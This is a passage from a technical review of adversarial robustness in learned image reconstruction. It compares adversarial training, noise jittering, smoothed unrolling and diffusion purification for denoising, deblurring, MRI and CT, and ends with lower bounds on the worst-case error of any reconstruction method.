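For A = diag(1, 0.1), exact inversion multiplies the two measurements by 1 and 10. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 1, the term λε²/(1 + λ) is 0.02, so the cap on these factors is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.02) = 3.33. The first factor stays at 1, which is below the cap, and the second falls from 10 to 3.33. This reduces the error caused by the perturbation from 0.2 × 10 = 2 to 0.67. However, the reconstruction keeps only 0.1 × 3.33, or one third, of the second pixel's signal, even without a perturbation. The average squared error under the shared perturbation falls from 4 to 0.89, while on clean measurements it rises from 0 to 0.44.

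Tikhonov regularisation with α = 0.02 would give the second pixel the same factor of 3.33, but it would also shrink the first pixel by 2%. The trained inverse leaves the first pixel unchanged until the budget reaches about 0.42, when the cap falls to 1. For larger budgets, it uses the same factor for both pixels. On a well-conditioned device, all the factors 1/s_i are moderate, so a small budget hardly changes the exact inverse.

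To test the theorem, Raj and colleagues trained a one-layer linear network on 50,000 simulated signals with 20 components and ten measurements each. They set two singular values of the operator to 0.001 and 0.0001. The learned matrix differed from the theoretical one by 2.4% in relative Frobenius norm.

### A separate perturbation for each image

The robust risk allows a different worst perturbation for each image. Raj and colleagues themselves call using one perturbation for all images sub-optimal, since it need not be the worst one for any of them. In their network experiments, a second network generates a perturbation for each set of measurements.

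In the two-pixel example, assuming a shared perturbation understates the effect of adversarial training. An attacker who knows the image can choose the sign of the perturbation so that it adds to the existing error, and the cross term no longer averages out. Suppose the pixel values follow a normal distribution. With the factor of 3.33, the average squared error under attack is 1.60 instead of 0.89. Minimising the same objective with a separate perturbation for each image lowers the second factor to 1.44, which leaves only 14% of that pixel's signal.

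Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, study training on the robust risk alone, with a separate perturbation for each image, for linear maps that act on each singular direction separately. They prove that an optimal map exists, but for a budget on the total length of e they report that there seems to be no closed formula. If each singular direction has its own budget ε, they do find one. Write x_i for the image's component along direction i. The rule compares ε/s_i, the largest change in x_i that a perturbation can imitate, with the typical size of x_i:

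- If ε/s_i is at most the average of |x_i|, the map inverts the direction exactly.
- If ε/s_i is at least the average of x_i² divided by the average of |x_i|, the map discards the direction.
- In between, it keeps part of the signal.

For normally distributed components with variance 1, the two thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25. With ε = 0.2, the map inverts directions with singular values above 0.25 and discards those below 0.16. For diag(1, 0.1), it returns the first pixel in full and sets the second to 0. This is harsher than the factor of 1.44 mainly because the objective has no separate term for clean measurements.

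### The best robust denoiser

Krainovic and colleagues found an exact solution under the usual limit on the perturbation's length, in a setting where all directions are alike. The task is denoising, so A is the identity and y is the image plus noise. The images are random combinations of d fixed patterns, so they lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the space of n-pixel images. The noise is Gaussian and spreads evenly over all n dimensions.

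Let S be the average energy (squared length) of the image, and N the average energy of the noise that falls inside the subspace, which is a share d/n of the total. The theorem concerns the limit of large d. Among all linear maps, the one with the smallest robust risk projects y onto the subspace, which removes the noise outside it, and then multiplies the result by a shrinkage factor

γ = (S − ε √(SN / (S + N − ε²))) / (S + N)

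as long as ε² < S. If the perturbation can have as much energy as the image, it can cancel the image completely, and the best linear map returns zero for every input. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to S/(S + N), the classical answer for random noise alone.

For a map of this form, the reconstruction error without an attack consists of the signal lost to shrinkage and the noise that remains. Its typical length is L = √(S(1 − γ)² + Nγ²). The map multiplies a perturbation of length ε by γ. The worst perturbation points in the same direction as the existing error, so the total length is L + γε and the robust risk is (L + γε)². Minimising this over the shrinkage factor γ gives the formula.

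Showing that no other matrix does better is harder, because for a general B the worst perturbation has no explicit form. Krainovic and colleagues use a duality argument to replace the maximum over all perturbations with a minimum over a single number. They then apply Jensen's inequality, a standard result on averages of convex functions, to show that a map with different factors in different directions can't do better than a map with one common factor. The resulting lower bound equals the risk of the shrinking projection as d grows.

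With signal energy S = 1, an effective noise level √N = 0.4 and a budget ε = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Denoiser | Shrinkage factor | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ε = 0 | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.397 |
| Best for ε = 0.3 | 0.762 | 0.150 | 0.379 |

The standard risk of the robust denoiser is SN/(S + N − ε²), which increases with the budget. Here it rises by 8%, while the robust risk falls by less than 5%. The gain is small because denoising has no weakly measured directions, so the ordinary denoiser never amplifies a perturbation and robust training can improve little. By contrast, in the ill-conditioned two-pixel example, capping one factor cut the squared error under attack by more than three quarters.

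Without random noise (N = 0), the formula gives γ = 1 for every budget below √S, so adversarial training changes nothing until the perturbation is strong enough to erase the image. At that point, the best map jumps to zero.

### Random noise in place of an attacker

From the formula for γ, Krainovic and colleagues derive that jittering can produce exactly the same denoiser. If the added noise has total variance J inside the subspace, the average squared error in training is S(1 − γ)² + (N + J)γ², and its minimum is at γ = S/(S + N + J). Setting this equal to the robust shrinkage factor and solving for J gives

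J = (ε²N + ε √(SN(S + N − ε²))) / (S − ε²).

In the example, J = 0.152, and indeed 1/(1 + 0.16 + 0.152) = 0.762. Training with this amount of noise gives the optimal robust denoiser without searching for perturbations.

Jittering can produce the robust denoiser, even though a random perturbation almost never points in the worst direction, because the only thing training can still choose is the shrinkage factor. More noise always lowers this factor, from 0.862 with no jitter towards 0, so every factor in that range, including the robust one, corresponds to some noise level. The level matters, because too little noise leaves the denoiser more vulnerable to the attack than necessary and too much shrinks the image more than the attack justifies. The required variance of 0.152 is larger than the energy of the attack, ε² = 0.09, because an attack adds its length directly to the length of the existing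 error, whereas random noise adds only its energy.

### When singular values differ

The argument from a single shrinkage factor also implies that the equivalence should fail when a device measures some directions more strongly than others. The best robust map then needs a different factor for each direction, but jittering has only one setting.

Krainovic and colleagues extend their analysis to a general forward operator A, again for images in a subspace. The relevant singular values are those of A restricted to the subspace, which can differ from those of A. Suppose a device records only the first of two pixels, so A = diag(1, 0), and all images are multiples of (0.6, 0.8). The singular values of A are 1 and 0. Restricted to these images, however, A has the single singular value 0.6, and the second pixel can be computed from the first. For the same reason, an accelerated MRI scan can have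 many different singular values on realistic images, even though it records each Fourier sample fully or not at all.

Their general formula for the optimal factors is a conjecture. For a general operator, the robust risk is an average, over images and noise, of a minimum over one variable μ. For large d, the expression being minimised should be nearly the same for every image, so Krainovic and colleagues assume that they can take the average first and the minimum afterwards. With S and N as before, the optimal factors are then

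b_i = β_i − √(β_i² − μ), where β_i = (1 + μ(s_i² + N/S)) / (2s_i),

and one value of μ, which a computer can find easily, serves for all directions. Directions with s_i = 0 get the factor 0. No factor can exceed √μ, so this map also has an upper limit on amplification. Jittering gives b_i = s_i / (s_i² + (N + J)/S), which is a Tikhonov filter. The two families have different shapes, and they agree in general only if all the singular values are equal.

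Without random noise, the conjectured formula simplifies to the smaller of 1/s_i and μs_i. This inverts strongly measured directions exactly. When s_i is below 1/√μ, the factor shrinks in proportion to s_i, whereas the map of Raj and colleagues applies the same capped factor to all weak directions.

Suppose that A measures half of the signal's directions at full strength and the other half at a tenth of it, without noise. The image has an energy of 1, divided equally between the halves, and the budget is ε = 0.3. In the limit of large d, this gives:

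| Reconstruction | Factor, strong half | Factor, weak half | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Jittering at its best noise level | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.497 | 0.673 |
| Conjectured optimum | 1 | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.585 |

The conjectured optimum keeps only 1% of the signal in the weak half and leaves the strong half intact. Because jittering adds the same noise everywhere, bringing the weak factor down from 10 to 0.31 also removes 24% of the signal in the strong half. Jittering is worse than the optimum on both measures of risk, but it closes most of the gap between exact inversion and the optimum. Noise of a different strength in each direction could reproduce the optimal factors, but choosing the strengths would require knowing those factors first.

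The weak half of the image reaches the detector with a length of 0.1 × √0.5 = 0.07. For perturbation budgets below this length, the formula gives exact inversion. Once a perturbation can cancel the weak half completely, the formula sets that half to zero, just as the denoiser returns zero once the perturbation can cancel the whole image.

Krainovic and colleagues tested the conjecture in simulations with 50-dimensional signals among 100 pixels, using two operators, one with singular values that fall linearly and one with singular values that fall geometrically, as powers of 0.7. They trained linear one-layer networks adversarially, and the robust risk essentially matched the formula's prediction. For both operators, the best jittering level left a gap that was small compared with the damage to the ordinary map. The simulations are good evidence for the formula at these sizes and for these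 operators, but they do not prove it.

### Robustness as regularisation

All the robust maps above shrink weakly measured directions, as classical regularisation does. This link between robustness and regularisation was known before adversarial training. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, looked for the x that minimises the worst-case mismatch between Ax and y when both A and y have unknown errors of bounded size. The solution can be interpreted as Tikhonov regularisation, and the size of the errors determines the weight α, which engineers otherwise have to tune. Finding it takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of A.

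The core of the argument is short. In the version that Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) give in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, only A is uncertain. If the error D can stretch no vector by more than a factor ρ, then

max over D of ‖y − (A + D)x‖ = ‖y − Ax‖ + ρ‖x‖.

The left side cannot be larger, because Dx has length at most ρ‖x‖. The two sides are equal when Dx has length ρ‖x‖ and points opposite to the mismatch y − Ax, because subtracting Dx then lengthens the mismatch by ρ‖x‖. Protecting against errors in A is therefore the same as penalizing the norm of the image.

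For the two-pixel device with measurements (3, 0.2), exact inversion gives (3, 2), which remains the best answer for ρ up to about 0.18. At ρ = 0.2, the robust answer is the Tikhonov solution with α = 0.0018, which lowers the second pixel to 1.69.

If only y is uncertain, the same reasoning adds a constant ε to the mismatch, so the best x does not change. This is compatible with the measurement-space argument of Raj and colleagues because the older work concerns how well one image fits one set of measurements, while adversarial training is about how far the reconstruction is from the true image, where B multiplies the error in y.

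Treating the training of B as a regression problem connects the two approaches. Each row b of B predicts one pixel from the measurements, so the training measurements form the uncertain data matrix. For a single training example, the worst prediction error is |b·y − x_j| + ε‖b‖, where x_j is the true pixel, so the perturbation again amounts to a penalty on the size of b. The match is no longer exact when training averages the squares of such errors, because squaring produces a cross term between the penalty and the error of each example. The strength of the penalty then depends on how well the map already fits the data. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show more generally that robust regression is not always equivalent to adding a penalty, and characterise the combinations of loss and uncertainty for which it is.

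*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) links adversarial training to distributionally robust training, in which the adversary alters the probability distribution of the data instead of single examples. It gives an exact formula for the budget at which setting all the regression coefficients to zero becomes optimal. This zero solution is the counterpart of the denoiser that returns zero.

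Regularisation theory also requires that a method's error disappear as the noise does. Tikhonov regularisation meets this requirement if α shrinks at a suitable rate. Burger and colleagues prove that adversarial training also meets it, for their class of linear maps and for images of finite average energy. If the training budget matches the size of the perturbations and both go to zero, the worst-case error, averaged over images, also goes to zero. The shrinkage therefore fades as measurements become more precise, and the trained map can recover weaker directions. The error here is the distance to the image without its null-space component, because that component adds the same amount to the risk whatever the amplification factors.

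## Training experiments with worst-case perturbations

The linear analysis predicts that adversarial training should help most where the forward operator weakens part of the signal, and that jittering should match it for denoising but fall somewhat short on other tasks. No formula gives the best robust neural network, so researchers test these predictions by training networks in several ways and then attacking each one.

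Such a comparison is reliable only if its attack is strong. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined recent defences for image classifiers and found that many seemed strong only because they disrupted the gradient that standard attacks follow. Most of these defences failed against attacks adapted to them. A network may also resist only perturbations of the size and kind used in training, and it may lose accuracy on clean measurements.

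### A second network as the attacker

Searching for a harmful perturbation of every training example is slow. Raj and colleagues instead train a second network, the generator G, to produce the perturbations. It takes the clean measurements Ax as input, and the two networks share one objective:

min over f, max over G of E [ ‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ₁‖f(Ax + G(Ax)) − x‖² + λ₂ max(0, ‖G(Ax)‖² − ε) ].

As in the linear analysis, the objective combines the errors on clean and perturbed measurements. The last term is a penalty that replaces the projection step of the usual search. Its weight λ₂ is negative, so a perturbation above the limit lowers the objective that G maximises. Training goes as follows:

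1. At first, f trains on clean measurements only. Perturbations computed for a network with random weights are themselves random, and they make the training diverge.
2. Once f produces reasonable images, the algorithm divides each batch of 128 images into four sets.
3. It updates G on one set to increase the error of the current f, uses the updated G to perturb that set, and moves on to the next. Tuning G to 32 images at a time makes the perturbations stronger.
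4. It then updates f once on the whole batch, with both the clean and the perturbed measurements.
5. The next batch starts with the latest G.

If each update of G is a single gradient step, every image passes through f three times per round, once to train G and twice to train f. Ordinary training needs one pass, and a ten-step search for the perturbation, with the same clean term in the loss, would need twelve.

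The penalty limits perturbations less strictly than a projection. In the experiment on handwritten digits, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was −0.1, so exceeding the limit raises G's objective whenever the squared error grows by more than a tenth as much as the squared length. However, the formula compares the squared length with ε rather than ε², so for a nominal budget of 2, the penalty starts at a length of √2, or about 1.4. The networks may therefore have trained on perturbations longer or shorter than the stated budget.

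This uncertainty does not affect the test. Raj and colleagues attacked each trained network with projected gradient ascent under a strict limit on perturbation size, so the results also show that the networks are robust to perturbations that the generator did not produce.

### Digits, faces and CT scans

The first experiments reconstruct handwritten digits with 784 pixels from 100 measurements each, and colour photographs of celebrities with 12,288 values from 1,000. Training used perturbations of length up to 2 for digits and 3 for faces. A perturbation of length 2 is about 7% as long as the measurement vector of a typical digit.

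Raj and colleagues used two kinds of forward operator. One is a random Gaussian matrix with a condition number close to 2. The other is a random part of a larger cosine transform matrix and is only mildly ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 8.9 for digits and 7.9 for faces. They compared the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, one trained with a penalty on large weights, and a Parseval network, whose training pushes the Lipschitz constant of every layer towards 1 or below.

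The adversarially trained network had the lowest robust risk for both operators and both datasets. It kept its advantage at perturbation budgets larger than the one used in training. In example face reconstructions at a budget of 10, more than three times the training budget, it produced much weaker artefacts than the ordinary and Parseval networks.

The benefit of adversarial training differed between the two operators, however. With the Gaussian operator, the adversarially trained network's lead was roughly the same at every budget, including zero. The attack must have added about as much squared error to this network as to the others, so adversarial training improved accuracy in general but did not lower sensitivity. With the cosine operator, all the networks had nearly the same error on clean measurements and the lead grew with the budget, so adversarial training did lower sensitivity.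 This difference agrees with the theorem for linear maps, in which a small budget hardly changes the inverse of a well-conditioned operator.

The theorem does not predict the better clean accuracy with the Gaussian operator, because no robust linear map can beat the exact inverse on noiseless data. Raj and colleagues conclude that adversarial training acts as a good regulariser, which is plausible for a network trained on a limited set of images. Their objective also contains a separate term for clean measurements, which protects accuracy. They did not compare against jittering, so it is unclear whether random noise would have brought the same benefit with less computation.

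In the conference version of the paper, Raj and colleagues add a CT experiment with FBPConvNet, a U-Net that removes artefacts from filtered back-projections. They simulated 143 X-ray views from clinical images and used reconstructions from 1,000 views as the true images. The attack altered the measurements, using gradients computed through the filtered back-projection. It caused streaks in the ordinary network's images, which were mostly absent from the adversarially trained network's images. The results are example images without error figures, so the loss of accuracy on clean scans, if any, is unknown.

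### Jittering against adversarial training

Krainovic and colleagues supply the missing comparison with jittering. They trained small U-Nets on three tasks:

- **Denoising:** removing Gaussian noise from colour photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, with 34,000 training images.
- **Deconvolution:** removing a Gaussian blur and noise from the same photographs.
- **Accelerated MRI:** reconstructing fastMRI knee images from a quarter of the usual measurements, with about 31,000 training slices.

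For photographs, the energy of the perturbation was up to 30% of the average energy of the clean measurements, which corresponds to 55% of their norm. For MRI, the limit was 3% of the energy, or 17% of the norm, which is far more than the 2.5% of the norm that Genzel and colleagues used on knee images.

Ordinary training gave a fairly robust denoiser, but the networks for deconvolution and MRI were more sensitive. For denoising, jittering lowered the robust risk as much as adversarial training did and gave a lower standard risk, an advantage that grew with the perturbation budget. For deconvolution and MRI, jittering removed much of the sensitivity, but adversarial training reached a lower robust risk. The linear analysis predicts this pattern.

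Two predictions of the theory also held for the denoising U-Nets. The best jittering level, found by training networks at many levels and comparing them on validation images, closely followed the theoretical formula. The formula requires the dimension of the subspace that contains the images, which Krainovic and colleagues assumed to be 32,000 out of 49,152. Photographs do not lie exactly in a subspace, so the agreement is a weaker test than it seems. When the perturbation had as much energy as the image, the adversarially trained U-Net returned an empty image, just as the best denoiser in the theory collapses to zero.

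Krainovic and colleagues attacked each trained network with a gradient search. None of the training methods adds anything to the network that would make its gradients unreliable, so the search needs no adaptation. However, it started from a zero perturbation, as it did during adversarial training, and this gives the adversarially trained network an advantage over the one trained with jittering. A stronger attack with random restarts could narrow the gap on deconvolution and MRI. The training was also matched to each perturbation budget, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve when the size of the attack is known in advance.

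Jittering produced smoother images than adversarial training, especially for deconvolution and at larger perturbation budgets. This fits the linear example in which half of the signal is measured strongly and half weakly, where jittering also removed part of the well-measured signal. In a medical image, such blur could hide a small structure.

### The cost of the search

On the denoising task of Krainovic and colleagues, adversarial training took 9.7 GPU hours, while ordinary training and jittering took 3.0 hours each. All three needed about 600 passes through the training data and a similar amount of memory. The search for worst-case perturbations had only three steps. With 30 steps, as in some MRI experiments, adversarial training would take about 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

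Krainovic and colleagues also tried to get the effect of jittering without the blur. For small noise, the expected training error with jittering is approximately

‖f(y) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the added noise in each measurement and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Penalising ‖J‖² directly is called Jacobian regularisation. Computing J in full would take one backward pass per output pixel, so they estimated its norm with a single random vector. On greyscale denoising, the resulting network was about as robust as the adversarially trained one and gave less blurred images than jittering, with a slightly higher standard risk. But each pass through the data took four times as long as with jittering, so the method saves little over a short adversarial search.

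A penalty on the network's weights was worse than jittering on both measures of risk. For a linear map, all of these methods are equivalent because the Jacobian is the weight matrix. In a deep network, the size of the weights is a much weaker indicator of how the output responds to the input.

### A network that stayed sensitive despite noise in training

Jittering gave weaker protection when Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) attacked four published deblurring networks in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*. Two of the networks are blind, meaning they infer the blur from the picture, and were trained on images without added noise. The other two, the deep Wiener network and learned gradient descent, receive the blur as an input and were trained with added noise. The deep Wiener network applies a classical deconvolution formula to features computed by a network, and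 learned gradient descent is an unrolled method.

The test set contained five faces and five general photographs, each blurred in eight ways. The attack took 250 steps and could change each pixel by at most 4, 8 or 12 out of 255 brightness levels. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructed faces in decibels.

| Network | Noise in training | No attack | Limit of 4 | Limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
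| MPRNet (blind) | No | 26.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| DeblurGAN-v2 (blind) | No | 27.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Deep Wiener | Yes | 22.9 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| Learned gradient descent | Yes | 27.0 | 24.1 | 21.4 |

At the smallest perturbation limit, the deep Wiener network lost 11 dB, so its root-mean-square error more than tripled. Learned gradient descent lost less than 3 dB, but part of this difference may come from a weaker attack on learned gradient descent. Gandikota and colleagues computed the perturbation through only ten unrolled steps, because a longer gradient computation required too much computation, and then tested it on a network with fifty steps.

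They also searched for perturbations that would produce a chosen image. With changes of 4 levels, the blind networks turned a photograph of a woman into one of a baby. The networks that were given the blur resisted such drastic changes, but at 12 levels the deep Wiener network changed a speed limit sign from 30 to 90. This network was harder to attack when the blur was smaller, as expected if the sensitivity comes from undoing the blur.

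A likely reason why Krainovic and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion is the amount of noise in training. They point out that the deep Wiener network had trained at constant noise levels, whereas they selected the level for each perturbation budget and found that the choice matters. Noise in training is therefore a useful defence only if someone tunes its level and checks the result with an attack. The architecture probably also matters, because the deep Wiener network has an explicit deconvolution step that amplifies weak patterns. The size of the attack does not explain the difference, because a change of 4 levels in every pixel is about 3% of the Euclidean norm of an image with medium brightness, which is also the relative size in one of their deconvolution examples.

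### Averaging over noise inside an unrolled network

Randomised smoothing replaces the reconstruction map f(y) with the average of f(y + η) over random draws of Gaussian noise η, so each reconstruction requires several runs of the network. Krainovic and colleagues note that smoothing does not change a linear map, because the noise averages out. Any gain must therefore come from the network's nonlinear behaviour.

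The simplest version averages the output of the whole network, which *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports to be ineffective for MRI. SMUG instead averages inside an unrolled network. The paper's main example is MoDL, which repeats two steps. A denoising network D cleans the current image, and then a data-consistency step computes the image that best balances agreement with the measurements against closeness to the output of D. SMUG makes ten noisy copies of the current image, applies D to each, and averages the results before the data-consistency step. It adds no noise to the measurements.

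The denoiser first learns to remove Gaussian noise added to clean images. The whole unrolled network then trains on the usual reconstruction error plus a stability term, which is the squared difference between the denoiser's output for the noisy current image and its output for the true image. Averaging the denoised copies equally can blur the result, so a weighted version trains a small extra network to weight each copy. Copies closer to the true image tend to receive larger weights.

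The method also works with other unrolled networks. The table shows its effect on VarNet for knee images at fourfold acceleration. The values are PSNR in decibels, averaged over 64 test images.

| Version of VarNet | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.8 | 30.2 | 23.8 |
| Smoothing of the whole network | 32.6 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| Smoothing in each step | 32.6 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
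| Weighted smoothing in each step | 32.8 | 31.4 | 28.3 |

Smoothing in each step cut the damage from the attack from 9 dB to less than 5 dB, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Liang and colleagues also compared MoDL with smoothing against an adversarially trained MoDL. On brain scans, the two did about equally well under attack, but adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data much more. This differs from the results of Raj and colleagues, who kept a clean term in the objective.

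The adversarial network was trained at a perturbation level of 0.02, relative to the largest measurement. On knee images, weighted smoothing was more than 1 dB better than the adversarial network at that level, and it stayed better up to a level of about 0.08, four times the training level. The experiments limited only the change to each measurement, so they do not cover perturbations limited by total length.

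Liang and colleagues searched for perturbations separately for each method, which is a better test than reusing perturbations made for the original network, but their main comparison used only ten steps. A smoothed network gives a slightly different gradient for each draw of noise, so a good attack has to average over many draws or take more steps. The VarNet results could therefore overstate the advantage of smoothing, although a weak attack alone would not explain why smoothing also did better under random noise.

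They also prove a bound on how far a perturbation can change the output. For an operator with a null space, the bound remains limited as the number of unrolled steps grows only if the standard deviation of the smoothing noise exceeds 0.8 times the largest norm of the denoiser's output. An image of 320 × 320 pixels has a norm 320 times its root-mean-square brightness, so the noise's standard deviation would have to be more than 250 times that brightness. At any practical noise level, the bound grows with every step and does not explain the robustness that Liang and colleagues measured.

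### Changes that the budget leaves out

A perturbation budget covers additive errors, but scans can also differ from the training data in other ways, such as acceleration rate. Liang and colleagues trained their networks at fourfold acceleration and tested them without an attack at rates from twofold to eightfold. Almost all the methods were less accurate at rates other than fourfold. Smoothed unrolling did best from threefold to eightfold, while adversarial training did slightly better at twofold. Adversarial training also protected less against random noise than against the attack used in training.

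*On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) reports that tiny spatial transformations of the input also degrade MRI networks. The paper extends adversarial training to search over these transformations as well as additive perturbations, and reports better results than with ordinary training or standard adversarial training. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) searches for small visible features, which matters for detecting knee lesions.

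In each case, training covers the changes that the designers thought to include. Adding more kinds of change makes the search longer, and one that nobody anticipated may still occur.

### Diffusion models as a defence

A diffusion model trained on good images might remove perturbations without being trained on them. Liang and colleagues tested one such model, Score-MRI, as a standalone reconstruction method. It was only slightly less accurate than smoothed unrolling under attack, but less accurate on clean data and under random noise. It also needed about 150 sampling steps and nearly five minutes per scan, compared with 25 seconds for smoothed unrolling. Computing an attack gradient through so many random steps is difficult, so the test may overstate its accuracy under attack.

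Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification*, use a diffusion model to remove perturbations from the input of MoDL. They compute a crude image from the measurements and add Gaussian noise, which should mask the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and MoDL reconstructs the final image from its output. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact and too much erases the patient's anatomy, so they choose the amount by comparing the statistical distributions of images. Earlier work had tuned it by trial and error.

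Alkhouri and colleagues then fine-tune MoDL on purified images with ordinary noise, so training needs no adversarial examples. They report better robustness than with adversarial training or smoothing of the whole network, and they report that a purifier trained on knee scans also helps on brain scans. In an earlier version, the attack targeted only MoDL. The later version includes the purifier in the attack, which is necessary to test such a defence properly.

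The purifier does not filter the perturbation out of the measured data. After each denoising step, it adds A*(y − Az) to the current image z, where A* is the adjoint of A and maps measurements back to image space. In the single-coil model, this resets every measured Fourier sample to its value in y, so any perturbation in y remains in the purified image at the measured frequencies. The purifier can only supply more realistic values at the frequencies that the scanner skipped. This may still help MoDL, whose errors often arise from those missing frequencies.

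Overlapping teams produced the evidence for smoothed unrolling and diffusion purification and also trained the adversarial baselines. The results of adversarial training depend strongly on the perturbation budget, the number of search steps and the weight of the clean term in the loss, so an independent comparison with well-tuned baselines would be useful.

### Defences at reconstruction time

Retraining is impractical for a hospital that uses a network from a manufacturer. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) therefore proposes a method that leaves the network unchanged and corrects its input. The method uses cyclic measurement consistency, which means that if measurements are simulated from a good reconstruction, the image reconstructed from them should agree with the original data. A successful attack breaks this consistency, so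 the method searches a small neighbourhood of the received measurements for an input that restores it.

This reverses the attacker's search and takes a similar amount of computation, since every scan requires an optimisation through the network. Saberi and colleagues report that it substantially reduces the effect of attacks. In their conference slides for *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, they add that the method works with several unrolled networks and attack strengths, and without knowledge of the attack's details. They also report success against adaptive attacks, the most important test for a defence of this kind. The method is probably weakest against perturbations that produce a false but self-consistent image. In the low-dose CT attacks, for example, altered nodules fitted the original data nearly as well as the true ones.

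*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes how a diffusion model reconstructs images in order to reduce hallucinations. Each step of the baseline, diffusion posterior sampling, first moves the image in the direction that the model predicts will make it more realistic, then corrects it towards the measurements. The new method tests the stability of the first movement by shifting the image a short distance against the predicted direction and using the model to compute a new movement from there. It then applies the new movement to the unshifted image. The correction towards the measurements stays the same.

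The method was tested on 1,000 face images for each of three tasks. Three readers, who could also see the true image, compared its reconstructions with the baseline's. For each method, the table gives the number of images for which most readers preferred it.

| Task | PSNR, baseline → new | New method preferred | Baseline preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing square | 19.7 → 20.4 | 102 | 10 | 888 |
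| Removing Gaussian blur | 17.7 → 17.8 | 25 | 4 | 971 |
| Removing motion blur | 18.6 → 18.7 | 23 | 5 | 972 |

The gain is clearest for the missing square, where the model must generate content that the measurements contain no information about. Even there, readers had no preference for almost nine images in ten. The new method had a worse Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of realism, on all three tasks. On a broader set of photographs, readers preferred the new method for 8 of 1,000 deblurred images and the baseline for 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

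Jin and colleagues applied worst-case perturbations only as small shifts inside the sampler, not to the measurements y, so their results concern errors that the diffusion model itself makes. Whether the method would also resist a perturbation of y remains untested.

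## Proofs of what no reconstruction method can achieve

Every defence in these experiments left some error under attack. Better training may remove some of this error, but part of it follows from the forward operator and the perturbation budget alone, so no reconstruction map, classical or learned, can avoid it.

### Two images that fit one measurement

Take two images x₁ and x₂ whose noiseless measurements are at most 2ε apart, and let y be the point halfway between Ax₁ and Ax₂. A perturbation of length at most ε turns Ax₁ into y, and another turns Ax₂ into y. The reconstruction map receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same image f(y). By the triangle inequality,

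‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(y) − x₁‖ + ‖f(y) − x₂‖,

so at least one of the two errors is ‖x₁ − x₂‖/2 or more. The argument assumes nothing about f.

For A = diag(1, 0.1) and ε = 0.2, the images (3, 0) and (3, 4) give the measurements (3, 0) and (3, 0.4). A perturbation of length 0.2 can turn either measurement into (3, 0.2). The images are 4 apart, so every method has an error of at least 2 on one of them. Exact inversion returns (3, 2), which is 2 away from both. If any image is possible, no method has a smaller worst-case error than exact inversion, even though inversion magnifies the perturbation tenfold.

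The same limit applies to the robust risk. If only these two images occur, equally often, the attacker can always produce (3, 0.2), so the average squared error is at least 2² = 4, and adversarial training cannot lower this bound. In the linear analysis, training reduced the squared error under a shared perturbation from 4 to 0.89, but only because the pixels there had mean 0 and variance 1, which makes images so far apart rare. Getting below the two-image bound requires prior knowledge that rules out one of the images or makes it unlikely. For example, if engineers know that the second pixel lies between 0 and 1, the error that an attacker can force in that pixel falls from 2 to 0.5, which a method achieves by always returning 0.5.

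If the measurement matrix has a nontrivial null space, reconstruction errors are unavoidable even without an attacker (ε = 0). For example, diag(1, 0) maps the images (3, 2) and (3, 7) to the same measurement, so every method has an error of at least 2.5 on one of them.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, use this argument to define a quantity that a computer can estimate. For given measurements y, the feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y with a perturbation within the budget. Its diameter is the largest distance between two images in the set. Every method has an error of at least half the diameter on some image in the set. A method that always returns an image from the set never has an error larger than the full diameter, because the true image is also in the set. Iagaru and colleagues estimate diameters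 from samples of realistic images and prove that the estimates converge if the sampling is suitable. They apply the method to MRI, satellite images and handwritten digits. The estimate depends on the sample, so if a rare kind of lesion is missing from it, the computed error limit will be lower than the true one.

An image halfway between two realistic candidates minimises the larger of the two errors, but it is usually not realistic itself. If the candidates differ by a lesion, the midpoint shows the lesion at half strength. If both are equally likely and a distance d apart, returning the midpoint gives an average squared error of d²/4, while choosing one candidate gives d²/2. Training on squared error therefore favours the blurred midpoint, and a method that must produce sharp images has to choose a candidate without knowing which is correct. *The Double-Edged Sword* (Cohen, Rivlin and Freedman)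 describes a related trade-off between perceptual quality and uncertainty, and connects better-looking restorations with more hallucinations.

### Accuracy requires sensitivity

Now suppose that a map recovers both images correctly from unperturbed measurements. Its output has to change by ‖x₁ − x₂‖ while its input changes by only ‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖, so its Lipschitz constant satisfies

L ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ / ‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖.

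In the example, L is at least 4/0.4 = 10. A map with L = 2 would return images at most 0.8 apart, so its errors on the two clean measurements would add up to at least 3.2. High sensitivity is therefore not always a design fault. The factor of 143 that Gandikota and colleagues measured for a CT network is a fault only to the extent that it exceeds the sensitivity needed to tell realistic scans apart.

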